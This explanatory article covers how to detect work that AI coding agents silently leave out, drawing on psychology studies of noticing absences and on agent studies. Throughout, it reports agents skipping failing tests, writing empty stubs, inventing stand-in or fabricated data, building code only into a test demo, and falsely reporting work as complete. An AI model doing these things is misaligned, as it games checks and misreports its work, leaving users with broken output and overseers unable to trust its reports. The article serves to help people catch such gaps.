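# Detecting what an AI agent silently left out of a delegated task

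## What a silent omission is

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can carry out a task by itself. It reads files, runs commands, calls outside services and uses the results to choose its next step, repeating this until it stops. A user who delegates a task gives the agent the authority to carry it out. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that this authority comes with a good deal of discretion, because people describe tasks in short, loose instructions ("fix a piece of code") that leave the method open. The agent interprets the instruction, chooses the steps and decides how to describe what it did.

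The user gets back the work (changed files, a filled database, a document) and a work report, which is the agent's own account of what it did, often only a few paragraphs long. Some tools also keep an action record, a log of every tool call and its result. The record is the most reliable of the three but also the longest, and someone who delegated a job to save time may never open it.

A silent omission is a part of the requested work that the agent left out without telling the user. Mittal and colleagues drew on 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, and some of the complaints they paraphrase describe silent omissions. One user discovered later that the agent had not updated one of 15 files and had written a function that nothing called, although it had reported otherwise. Another user asked the agent to make failing tests pass, and it set the test program to skip them. Mittal and colleagues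 sort failures by the agent's conduct, so silent omissions fall under several headings, such as misreporting one's actions, gaming a check or stopping too early.

### An invoice import

Suppose a company asks an agent to import 240 invoice files into its database. The agent must convert foreign amounts with a live exchange-rate service, retry failed database writes, and keep the project's existing tests passing. It imports 180 of the files, converts every amount at a fixed rate written into the code, and doesn't add retries. When an existing test that checks rounding fails, the agent marks it as skipped. It then reports that the import is complete and the tests pass.

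The 60 missing files make this a partly completed bulk task. Item coverage, the share of items the agent processed, is 180 out of 240, or 75%. The fixed exchange rate is stand-in data, meaning invented, fixed or mocked values where the task called for real ones. Amounts converted this way look plausible and may be right for a day or two. The missing retry is a dropped requirement, and nothing in the program marks where it should have been. The program runs normally until a database write first fails, and then an invoice may be lost. The skipped rounding test is a weakened test.

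By November 2025, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, had built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and documented hundreds of failures. In a journal app, the agent set up automatic summaries with a placeholder key for an outside service and never asked for a real one. The call to the service failed, and the user saw a canned line that began "Today was a good day". The group also found agents leaving out failure messages and retry logic while making sure the app ran end to end without crashing. The tools have changed a lot since then, so these cases are better evidence of what a silent omission looks like than of how often today's agents produce one.

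A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the result. The statement that does the checking is an assertion. A rounding test might convert 10.00 dollars to euros at a rate of 0.9137, which gives 9.137, and assert that the program returns 9.14. If the program drops the last digit and returns 9.13, the assertion is false and the test fails.

A skip marker is a line above a test that makes the test program skip it. Programmers have honest uses for it. *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests*, a manual page for the widely used Python testing tool pytest, mentions tests that only make sense on Windows and tests that need a database that is currently unavailable. A run with skipped tests still comes out "green", meaning that no test failed. So the agent in the example is close to the truth when it reports that the tests pass, because every test that ran did pass,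 but the run skipped the one that would have failed.

A mock replaces a real component in a test so that the component doesn't have to run. A test of the currency conversion might use a mock of the exchange-rate service that always returns 0.9137. This is good practice because the test gives the same result every day and works without a network connection. But the test can pass even if nobody has ever reached the real service, so at least one test should run without the mock. If the same fixed number appears in the delivered program, it is stand-in data.

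A stub is a named function whose body does none of the required work. If the agent had written a "retry_failed_write" function for the invoice program that returned at once and did nothing, a reader skimming the function names would probably tick off the retry requirement. Testers use the word differently. *XUnit patterns* (Batchelder, 2007) quotes the software writer Martin Fowler's definition of a testing stub as something that gives canned answers to calls made during a test. Unlike the empty retry function, a testing stub does its intended job, so it isn't an omission.

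### Where the boundaries lie

The distinction between leaving something out and doing it wrong long predates AI agents. Swain and Guttmann drafted a handbook on human error in nuclear power plants in 1980 for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. They define an error of omission as failing to perform a task or part of it, such as one step. Performing the task or step incorrectly is an error of commission, as is doing anything out of order, at the wrong time or unnecessarily. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Patient Safety Terms*, a glossary for hospitals, distinguishes more briefly between doing something wrong and failing to do the right thing. In the invoice program, a formula that divides by the exchange rate where it should multiply would be a commission error, because the formula is present but wrong.

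Falling short is easy to distinguish from overstepping when the rules are written down. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow instructions, counts a failure as a shortfall if the rule required an action and as overstepping if the rule forbade one. Shortfalls made up 77.1% of the failures, mainly because the test contained about three times as many occasions for them. The failure rates were close, at 23.8% for rules that required an action and 20.8% for rules that forbade one. Omission also comes in degrees. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes a scoring scheme with a separate section for omission, which grades the output's completeness in five steps from everything present to nothing usable.

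In code, an omission can be hard to distinguish from an error. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a fix in which an agent checked whether a value was either True or False. Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the program still accepted a 1 that it should have refused. The paper labels this an omission because the refusal is missing, but the check could equally be called wrong. The fixed exchange rate is similar, since the number is visible in the code but the live lookup is absent. The practical reason to count both as omissions is that each line looks fine by itself, and a reviewer will object to it only if he already knows what the task required.

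An absence counts as an omission only if something called for the missing thing. Willemsen's *Omissions and expectations* reports four experiments on how ordinary people talk about omissions. If two friends agree to meet at a café and one does not turn up, speakers of languages such as German, French, Italian and Polish call that friend's absence an omission, but not the absence of everybody else in town. *Omissions*, Nelkin and Rickless's review of the philosopher Randolph Clarke's 2014 book of that name, reports a similar condition, that some "norm, standard, or ideal" must call for the act.

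For delegated work, the norm comes from the request. Suppose some of the 240 invoices are duplicates, and the company wanted each invoice imported only once but never said so. An agent that imports the duplicates has not dropped a requirement, because the user never stated one. A careful agent might have asked, but the gap is in the instruction. Some requirements fall in between because the request implies them without stating them. Nobody told the agent not to skip tests, but "keep the existing tests passing" makes little sense unless the tests run, so skipping them falls short of the request as an ordinary reader would understand it. Clarke deliberately leaves the boundary of the concept vague, and his reviewers wonder whether moral and legal questions need a sharper one. Anyone who checks an agent's work faces the same difficulty, and the usual remedy is to write down more of the requirements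 before the agent starts.

The definition does not depend on what the agent intended. In Clarke's recurring example, a man promises his wife he will buy milk on the way home, gets distracted and forgets. He has omitted to buy the milk without ever deciding not to. The NRC handbook likewise treats most errors in power plants as unintentional, as when a maintenance technician takes a phone call, returns to the wrong place in the procedure and skips a step. An AI agent's intent is even harder to determine, but finding the gap does not require knowing it. The 60 invoices are missing from the database whether the agent stopped early, lost its place or had picked up a habit in training of presenting unfinished work as finished. The handbook also warns against equating an error with its consequences. The missing retry is an omission even if the database never refuses a write and the gap causes no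 harm.

### Silent and disclosed

If the agent had delivered the same program but reported its four omissions, none of them would have been silent. It could have written that it imported 180 of the 240 files because it could not read the format of the rest, used a fixed exchange rate because it had no key for the live service, had not yet added a retry, and skipped the rounding test because that test fails. The user could then supply the key, send the agent back to work, or decide that 180 invoices are enough for today.

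Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review folders of files and sorted the incomplete reviews by what the agent told the user. Some agents admitted the gap, some didn't mention it, and some claimed to have read everything. The paper uses the word "omission" only for the second group. A false claim of completeness conceals a silent omission too, because the user still doesn't know about the gap. It also adds an overclaim, which is a statement in the work report that the agent's own action record contradicts. In the invoice case, "the import is complete" is an overclaim because the record shows 180 files going in, but the agent made no specific claim about the retry, which it never mentioned.

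A report can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. One agent in the study, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, had to review 221 program files before a release. It truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. (Compiling a file means having the computer translate it, which the agent can do without reading it.) Another agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had 240 mathematical proofs to check and read 74 of them line by line. It reported that number and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you". Its review was much less complete than the first agent's, but its user knew where to look next.

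### The reference list

Unlike a wrong line, an omission leaves nothing in the output for a reviewer to point to. If an agent imports only 180 of the 240 invoices in a company's folder, the database looks the same as it would if the company had only 180 invoices. The shortfall becomes visible only when someone compares the database with the folder.

That folder is a reference list, a record of what the delivered work should contain that is independent of the work itself. Requirements, input files and the earlier version of the tests can also serve as reference lists. Each of the four gaps in the invoice import needs its own comparison.

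| Gap | Kind of omission | Reference list | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 files not imported | Bulk task done in part | The input files in the source folder | Match each file to an entry in the database; 60 have none |
| Fixed exchange rate | Stand-in data | The user's written requirements | Look for a call to the live service in the code and the action record |
| No retry | Dropped requirement | The user's written requirements | Look for code that repeats a failed write, or make a write fail and watch |
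| Rounding test skipped | Weakened test | The tests as they stood before the agent began | Set the two versions side by side; one test has a new skip marker |

Two of these gaps, the typed-in rate and the skip marker, are visible in the code, so an alert reader could notice them. But a fixed rate would be correct if the company had asked for its yearly budget rate, and a skip marker is correct on a Windows-only test, so the reader still needs the requirement or the old test to know that something is wrong. The missing files and the missing retry leave no trace in the code, and people are bad at noticing such absences unprompted.

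The list has to be independent of the delivered work. If the reviewer counts the entries in the import program's log, he will find 180 attempts and 180 successes. If he works from a plan the agent wrote for itself, any requirement the agent dropped while planning will be missing from both the plan and the program, so comparing them won't reveal the omission. It also helps to match items by name. An agent that imported 180 files and then imported 60 of them again would leave 240 entries in the database, so the total would be correct even though 60 files were missing.

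The action record cannot replace the list either, because it shows what the agent did, not what it should have done. Smyth and colleagues could identify incomplete reviews because they had both a fixed set of files for each task and a complete record of what each agent had read. They had also planted defects in the files and, before running any agent, wrote down each defect and the exact lines a reviewer would need in order to find it. They could therefore count a defect as missed if an agent's review did not mention it.

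Checking work against a reference list can only reveal omissions of items that someone put on the list. The company wants to import each duplicated invoice only once, but nobody included this in the written requirements, so comparing the work with them won't reveal its omission.

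## Why people overlook what is missing

Nothing in the invoice program shows that the retry is missing, so a reader has to think of it unaided. Psychologists have studied this difficulty since the 1960s, with tasks ranging from pigeons pecking for food to shoppers rating a pen. Most experiments found that people notice and use what is present more readily than what is absent. The size of the gap varies a lot, and two studies of physicians found no clear gap.

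### The feature-positive effect

*Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) traces the effect to a pigeon experiment by Jenkins and Sainsbury (1969). The birds had to tell apart two displays that were identical except that one had an extra feature. In one version, a bird got food for pecking at the display with the feature, and in the other, for pecking at the display without it. Although both versions used the same two displays, the birds learned faster when the feature meant food.

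Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) found the same effect in people. They showed participants cards with four symbols each, such as a triangle or a circle. Participants guessed whether each card was "good", learned whether they were right, and tried to work out the rule. They needed 17.8 cards on average to find the rule when good cards had a triangle, and 62.9 when good cards had no triangle.

A likely reason is that the two rules differ in how many candidates a person must consider. A participant can go through the four symbols on a good card one by one, but to find the missing symbol he has to remember what earlier cards had on them. Rassin points out that the number of things absent from a card is in principle infinite. Nobody has properly tested this explanation against its rivals. Still, a code reviewer is in much the same position, since he can check whether each line is right but has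 no list of the missing lines.

The effect is weaker in some people and in some tasks. Rassin gave 82 students ten puzzles, each a page with ten groups of symbols, and asked them to work out what predicted the appearance of a cat in some of the groups. The students solved an average of 2.93 of the five puzzles in which a symbol's presence predicted the cat, and 2.52 of the five in which a symbol's absence did. About 40% of the students did better on presence, 40% did equally well on both, and 20% did better on absence. These differences between people weren't very stable. When 66 students took the test twice, five weeks apart, the correlation between their two scores was only 0.34, so it would be hard to identify a colleague who is naturally good at noticing omissions.

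The gap in these puzzles may be small because all ten groups of symbols stayed on the page and the students had no time limit, so they could compare the groups directly instead of relying on memory. Rassin did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a reviewer with the old and new versions of a file side by side should miss less than one who reads only the new version.

### Clues that fail to appear

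In *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime* (2013), Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues studied how people weigh evidence when they already know the rules and don't have to find them. The title alludes to a Sherlock Holmes story in which a watchdog's silence is the decisive clue. The researchers described two decks of 100 cards to 126 students in Milan. Each card had some letters printed on it, and a table gave the number of cards in each deck with each letter. The students then learned which letters a particular card had and which it lacked, and had to say which deck it probably came from.

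A simpler version with two letters shows what the task requires. Suppose each deck has 100 cards. In deck 1, 60 cards have a B and 90 have a C. In deck 2, 30 have a B and 40 have a C. The card drawn has a B but no C. The B makes deck 1 twice as likely as deck 2. But only 10 cards in deck 1 lack a C, while 60 in deck 2 do, so the missing C makes deck 2 six times as likely as deck 1. If the letters are independent and both decks were equally likely at the start, the two clues together make deck 2 three times as likely as deck 1, so anyone who considers only the B will choose the less likely deck.

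In the real problems, which had four or five letters, the letters on the card always pointed to one deck and the missing letters to the other. Students in the first experiment chose correctly about 66% of the time when the letters on the card pointed to the right answer, but only about 33% when the missing letters did. That is the rate expected from guessing among the three options (deck 1, deck 2 or equally likely). In two further experiments, students saw the number of cards *without* each letter, either alongside the original numbers or in place of them. This did not help, and they were right about 24% and 26% of the time when the answer depended on the missing letters. Students who relied most on the letters they could see also tended to be more confident.

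A manager checking whether the agent has finished the invoice import has to weigh both what is present and what is missing. The tests pass and there are rows in the database, but the action record contains no call to the live exchange-rate service. The missing call should count for more, because a finished import would almost certainly have made it, while an unfinished one can easily pass the tests and add some rows.

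This bias may be reasonable. According to Cherubini and colleagues, Newman and colleagues suggested that most features are absent most of the time, so a feature's presence usually carries more information than its absence. The bias causes trouble only when the task called for the missing thing, as with the retry.

### Search asymmetry

Missing things are hard to notice even when people know exactly what to look for. Treisman and Souther (1985), in *Search Asymmetry*, asked eight students to find the odd one out among 1, 6 or 12 circles. Depending on the condition, the odd circle was either the only one with a short vertical line through its base or the only one without it. The students pressed one key if the odd circle was there and another if it wasn't.

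Each extra circle on the card added 4.0 milliseconds to the time the students took to find the circle with the line, and 19.7 milliseconds to the time they took to find the plain one. Going from 1 circle to 12 therefore added about 44 milliseconds to the search for the line and 217 to the search for the plain circle. The students also missed the plain circle on 13.9% of the cards where it sat among 11 circles with lines, while error rates in all the other conditions were below 4%.

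Treisman and Souther attribute the difference to early vision, which can register a line anywhere on the card without examining the circles individually. That is enough when only one circle has a line. When only one circle lacks a line, there are lines all over the card, and the viewer has to go from circle to circle to find the one without. The timings fit this kind of search. When no plain circle was present, each extra circle added 38.9 milliseconds, about twice as much as when there was one. People who check circles one at a time find the target halfway through on average, but they have to check every circle before they can say it isn't there.

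These times are for glances at simple shapes, so the figures don't apply to reading code, but the logic of the search does, at least in part. A text search for the skip marker will find every skipped test in a project at once. To find the one test that has lost its assertion, a reviewer or a program has to check every test for an assertion.

### Omission neglect

Advertisements leave things out on purpose, and consumer researchers have studied how buyers respond. They call insensitivity to missing information "omission neglect". *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) summarises work by Kardes and Sanbonmatsu (1993) and others on people who judge a single product from a short description. People often form strong opinions with high confidence even when the description leaves out important features. Ideally, a buyer who knows little should give a moderate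 rating and feel unsure of it.

Some buyers don't notice when information about a product is missing. Others assume that the missing features resemble the ones described, so they may expect a beautiful product to work well. Similarly, a reviewer who sees tidy code and a conversion that looks right could assume that the agent also dealt with failed writes.

The paper's own experiments tested whether a good mood makes people more alert to omissions. In one, 39 students did a word-association task with either cheerful or neutral words and then read a description of a pen. It listed four good features, such as writing smoothly, and left out four others, such as ink that doesn't smear. On a seven-point scale, the cheerful group's willingness to buy the pen was 1.2 points lower, and their ratings of the unmentioned features were 0.8 points lower. The two groups' ratings of the listed features did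 not differ significantly, which suggests that the cheerful students weren't simply harsher.

The sample is small, and a lower rating is only indirect evidence that somebody noticed a gap. Two of the later experiments address the second problem by testing whether participants wanted more information, and the cheerful ones did. Improving reviewers' moods is not a practical way to check an agent's work, so the earlier findings on expertise are more useful here. People who know a type of product well, or who already have criteria for judging it, are more likely to notice what a description leaves out. Someone who has written code that imports invoices will probably think of failed writes, but an accounts manager may not.

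Omission neglect is easy to confuse with omission bias, a term from research on moral judgement for the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. Omission bias affects how people assign blame for an omission they already know about. It might make a reviewer too lenient about the missing retry after finding it, but it doesn't make the omission harder to notice.

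### The pruned fault tree

An incomplete list can hide an omission as well as reveal one. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. It covered the reasons a car might fail to start, with branches such as the battery, fuel system and ignition, and a final branch for all other problems. Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw a version missing several main branches. Everyone estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

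People who saw the pruned tree should have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems", but they raised that category far too little and gave most of the difference to the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, even though they surely knew that ignition systems fail. So expertise may help less when somebody else has already drawn up the list. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a work report with seven headings could assume that the job had only seven parts.

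### Asking what is missing

If people can reason about absences but rarely do so unprompted, asking them directly should help. Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026), in *Making Absence Visible*, tested this with 100 adults recruited online. Participants looked at bar charts of the political regimes people live under, their daily income, and sources of energy. Each chart showed an entity called E1, which the researchers had designed to be concentrated in one category, with little or nothing in others.

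Half the participants saw E1 beside a single reference, the figures for the whole world. The other half saw it beside two or three concrete examples, such as Costa Rica, Cuba and France in the energy chart. Everyone first described how E1 compared with the rest of the chart. The researchers then showed them the same charts again and asked what they would have expected to see in E1 that was "missing or notably minimal". A language model classified each of the 600 written answers by whether it expressed an absence.

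| Question | Answers mentioning an absence, E1 beside the world figures | Answers mentioning an absence, E1 beside examples |
|---|---|---|
| How does E1 compare? | 30.7% | 50.0% |
| What is missing? | 88.0% | 91.3% |

Before the prompt, participants typically noted that gas made up 70% of E1's production, much more than elsewhere. After it, they wrote that E1 lacked nuclear, hydro and wind power. The data had not changed, so most participants were evidently able to see the gap.

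Concrete examples helped only when they came before the prompt. Ben Shoshan and colleagues think that people who see a few examples have to form their own idea of what is normal and then compare E1 with it. Alternatively, seeing three countries with hydro power may make its absence in a fourth more obvious. The advantage was clear for energy, at 58% against 28%, but for regimes and income it was small enough that it could be due to chance. The combined comparison also treats three answers from one person as if they came from three people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

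The jump after the prompt is much larger, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from better detection. The prompt always came second, so participants had already studied each chart once. The opening question also didn't ask anyone to look for faults. A person might have noticed that E1 had no hydro power but thought the gas was more worth mentioning, and the study would count this as a failure to detect the absence.

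The scoring also makes the prompted figures look better. The language model judged whether an answer conveyed the idea of absence, not whether it named the right category, and nearly any answer to "what is missing?" will mention something missing. The model agreed well with a linguist who independently coded 120 of the answers, but the linguist used the same criterion. Some participants still went wrong. One asked for data labels and an explanation of terms, and another said that nothing was missing because the bars added up to 100%.

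The study also did not measure false alarms. Every chart in E1 lacked something, so nobody knows how many participants would have named a missing category in a complete chart. This matters for anyone who wants to use the prompt on an agent's work, because a reviewer who always answers "error handling" when asked what is missing would catch the dropped retry but would also send back programs with nothing wrong.

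Charts are much easier to check than code. In this study, the reference was on the same screen as E1, and there were only a few categories, all named. A missing retry doesn't leave a visible gap in code the way a missing category does in a chart. Experiments on software inspection give more direct evidence about code, so this study is better read as showing that a question can redirect attention, not that nine out of ten reviewers would find an omission if told to look.

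### Physicians reviewing AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, studied a task closer to checking an agent's output. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit the drafts before sending. Four drafts contained planted faults, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One got a medicine's name wrong, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

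Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four faults, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one physician fixed all four, and physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits.

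*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each. In the paper's own tests, language models had far more trouble with omissions than with errors, but the paper calls the comparison with physicians only indicative because the task and the texts were different.

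An older study that Cherubini and colleagues discuss supports this. Christensen-Szalansky and Bushyhead (1981) found no significant sign that physicians in a real clinic undervalued the absence of a symptom when making a diagnosis. They were cautious about this finding because an absent symptom may often go together with a present one, so a physician who used only the present one would appear to be using both.

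Chance could explain part of the conflict with the laboratory results. Biro and colleagues planted only four faults, so if two of them count as omissions, the comparison rests on about 40 judgements of each kind. With catch rates around 30%, chance could hide a difference of about 20 percentage points. The results would still rule out a gap as wide as the one in the triangle experiment, if the two studies were comparable.

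The planted omissions also differed from a missing retry. The reply about the sick child left out the urgent warning but contained advice about stomach viruses, which gave the physician a wrong statement to object to. The physician could also read the child's symptoms in the original message and, because of medical training, might think of ketoacidosis before reading the draft. Biro's physicians therefore had a reference to compare the draft with and some idea of what a good answer would contain, both of which help people notice absences.

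The objective errors were not easy to see. Outdated vaccination advice looks correct to anyone who doesn't remember the current guidance, so finding it takes outside knowledge, just as finding an omission does. In the laboratory tasks, by contrast, the feature that was present was obvious, such as a line through a circle. An agent's commission errors range from obvious ones, such as a bug that crashes the program, to ones that are harder to notice, such as a slightly wrong tax rate. How much harder omissions are to find may therefore depend a good deal on which errors one compares them with.

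Trust in the AI probably lowered both rates. In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 14 of the 18 drafts were fine. Biro and colleagues, quoted in Medical Economics, suggest that reliable drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. A physician who sends a draft without really reading it will miss errors and omissions equally often.

Research on this kind of misplaced trust uses "omission error" in yet another sense, to mean a *person's* failure to act because an automated system raised no alarm. A person who follows a system's wrong advice makes a "commission error". Under these definitions, a physician who sends the stomach-bug reply has made a commission error, even though the draft's main fault is leaving out the urgent warning.

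The physicians were asked to review and correct drafts, yet they caught only about a third of the faults. In the chart study, by comparison, roughly 90% of prompted answers mentioned an absence. People asked to review a draft aren't told that something is missing or what kind of thing it might be. The physicians also knew what a proper reply to a sick child's parent should contain. Someone who delegates an invoice import because he doesn't know how to write one may not know what the finished work should contain, so the laboratory results are probably a better guide to how he will do.

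## Dropped requirements, stubs and stand-in data

Someone who doesn't know what the finished work should contain will probably judge it by running it. An invoice program that starts without errors and fills the database with plausible amounts looks finished, even if parts of it do nothing. A requirement may have no code. A function may be empty, or return the same value for every input. The agent may have invented the figures on the screen, or written a component that the rest of the program never uses.

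### Requirements with no code

A missing requirement is easy to overlook when the main feature works. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent had to move the features of an old system into new code. It tended to carry over the core of each feature but left out 42 neighbouring modules, such as those that import data in batches, generate reports and send email notifications. It also left out 22 database operations and 20 rules, such as checks on what users type into a form. Only six of the problems were bad implementations. The agent had the old source code, which contained most of the missing parts. The researchers could count the omissions because they had the old code too.

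An agent can leave out a single requirement from an otherwise working program. *Zero2Repo* (2026) asks agents to build complete programs from a written specification and grades them with hidden tests, all of which must pass. Most graded failures were near misses, in which a program might pass 387 of 388 tests but lack one rule stated in the specification. A user trying out such a program would probably never notice the missing rule.

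An agent's tests can miss the same things its code leaves out, and so can its plan. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents recreated existing command-line utilities without seeing the original code. Later builds exposed several missing and incomplete features that the agents' tests had not detected, and fixing them took about another week.

Some models disclose such gaps more often than others. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents extended their own code over a series of steps, and researchers labelled 2,157 of their final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. The two Claude models named gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%. A step can also fail because the code is wrong, so these figures measure silence about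 failures of all kinds, not just omissions.

### Functions that do nothing

In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to write C++ code from 166 sections of public requirements documents. One model had to write a function that validates a website's HTML. In its reasoning, it described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, but the function it wrote contained only comments and the statement "return true". This function compiles and gives the right answer whenever the page is valid.

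Mahmud and colleagues found that the models left 27.8% of functions as stubs when the prompt asked only for C++ code, and 28.5% when it asked for secure code. Their program counted a function as a stub if its body was empty, only printed something or returned a constant, or contained wording such as "in a real implementation" where the logic should have been. Functions with empty bodies made up 18.2% of all functions. Two people checked 100 functions by hand. One agreed with 65% of the program's stub labels and the other with 82%, so the true rate may be somewhat lower.

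These figures are weak evidence about commercial coding agents, because the models had between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and wrote each function in one attempt. When the researchers sent compiler errors back to three of the models and asked again for missing functions, the share of functions that were stubs or missing fell from 28.1% to 16.5% over two rounds.

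There is less evidence on larger models. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, studied Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. They emptied functions in real software projects, had an agent rewrite them, and used another language model to sort the results into ten categories by how they differed from the human originals. The category INCOMPLETE covers attempts that left at least one function empty, made it stop with a "not implemented" error, or had it return a value next to a TODO comment.

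Patel and colleagues don't report how many attempts fell into this category. They also discarded attempts that failed the project's existing tests, which probably removed most of the stubs. Their definition of incomplete code is narrower than the one in *Décalage* because it excludes functions that return a constant without a comment.

### Invented data

Stand-in data makes an unfinished feature look finished because something appears on the screen. The canned summary in DAPLab's journal app is a simple example. The problem is familiar enough that *VISTA* (2026), a test in which agents build applications, includes an instruction to show data served over the network, "not hard-coded placeholders".

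Agents doing scientific work provide more serious examples. *PRBench* (2026) asks agents to reproduce the results of physics papers. Some wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors or slow calculations, and produced output files in the required format with fabricated numbers. In one task the program looked like a complete simulation, but several key results were wrong by orders of magnitude. This would not have been obvious from the output files alone, but the researchers could see it because they had the correct values.

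Other stand-ins are plausible enough to go unnoticed. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), which describes agents for the Earth sciences, mentions an answer that put an inland city about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast. The figure was roughly right, but it wasn't in the data supplied to the agent. After a failed download, agents in the same project filled variables with random numbers and named the variables as if they held output from a scientific model.

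*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case that is harder to judge. An agent running MiniMax M3 had to combine the results of several published trials. The tool it used to read one trial returned a message that the numbers were in images it could not read, and that it could not make them up. The agent then worked out its own values from assumed baselines and fragments of text, and reported the combined effects with confidence intervals and p-values. Some of its other inputs were genuine, and its code comments openly called the step a reconstruction, but the main conclusion depended on numbers that nobody had measured.

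Most reported rates for this kind of failure are old. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that about 80% of the cases inspected in MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, had fabricated or invalidated experimental results. That figure is for earlier agents and includes results that were invalid for other reasons.

A program can also use real data most of the time and switch to a stand-in when something goes wrong. Patel and colleagues call this a silent fallback. The invoice program might fetch the live exchange rate on most days but use 0.9137 whenever the service doesn't answer. The amounts would usually be right, and nothing would distinguish the wrong ones. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) found a similar fallback in an AI system that used random numbers in place of learned data when an optional piece of software wasn't installed. A developer who had that software would never see the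 problem.

### Components that nothing calls

The same audit of 25 modules found several that seemed complete but were disconnected from the rest of the system. Only four affected the system's output. One component connected four others but never called any of them. Two modules had a single caller, which no other part of the program loaded. The audit covered one unusual system, so it doesn't show how often coding agents cause this problem.

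*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on this problem. The experiment used GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 as its model. The agent had to rebuild a React table component from Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of interface parts, so that it worked with Angular. React and Angular are both frameworks for building web pages. The instructions asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" that other programmers could put into their own applications. The agent could read the original code, which settled any question about how the table should behave.

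The researchers had 222 hidden tests that operate the table in a browser. One test clicks a column heading and checks that the sort arrow moves there. A library can't appear in a browser by itself, so the tests run on a demo, a small application that displays the tables. A demo normally uses the library, but these tests don't check whether it does.

In one condition, the agent never saw the tests, and the researchers ran them afterwards. In another, it could run the tests as often as it liked but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. The prompt told it to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal". In a third, the agent could also run the tests, but the prompt omitted this warning and some other guidance. Each model had three runs in each condition, for a total of 18.

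| Condition | Model | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Library parts unused or absent in each run, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests without warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
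| Tests without warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries, each lacking between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. The agents wrote their own tests, but these didn't cover using the table the way a user would. One agent considered testing in a browser and decided that "the unit tests cover the logic". Another described its work as "complete and verified", though the library passed only 165 of the 222 tests. The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 belongs with this group, because the agent had access to the tests but never ran them.

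The other 11 runs used the tests, and each passed 221 or 222 of them. In seven of these runs, however, the agent had put at least some of the working code in the demo and left the matching part of the library unused or missing.

Ma and colleagues established this by auditing four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They first checked whether the library had code for each part, such as a method that records which rows the user has selected, and then whether the demo called that code. They classed a part as dead if the demo had its own copy and never called the library's version, and as absent if the library had no such code. Of the 44 parts in the 11 runs, 24 were in use, 12 were dead and 8 were absent.

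The absent parts are plainly dropped requirements. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, although the work report listed sorting, selection and resizing as finished. The dead parts are less clear-cut, since another programmer could still import the unused sorting code and it might work. But the hidden tests never ran that code, so a score of 222 doesn't show whether it works.

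### Emptying a method

To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues emptied methods in the libraries and reran the tests (ablation). Two runs without the warning, one with each model, had each scored 222 and passed all 29 column-resizing tests. In the Claude run, the demo called the library, and 12 of the 29 tests failed when the researchers made the method that sets a column's width return immediately. In the GPT-5.5 run, the demo had its own resizing code, and all 29 tests still passed after the researchers emptied the library's methods.

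The 17 tests that still passed in the Claude run presumably check things that don't depend on changing a column's width. So even a few failures show that a method is in use. When nothing fails, either the program doesn't use the method or the tests don't exercise that feature. Here the tests did exercise resizing, so the library code had to be dead.

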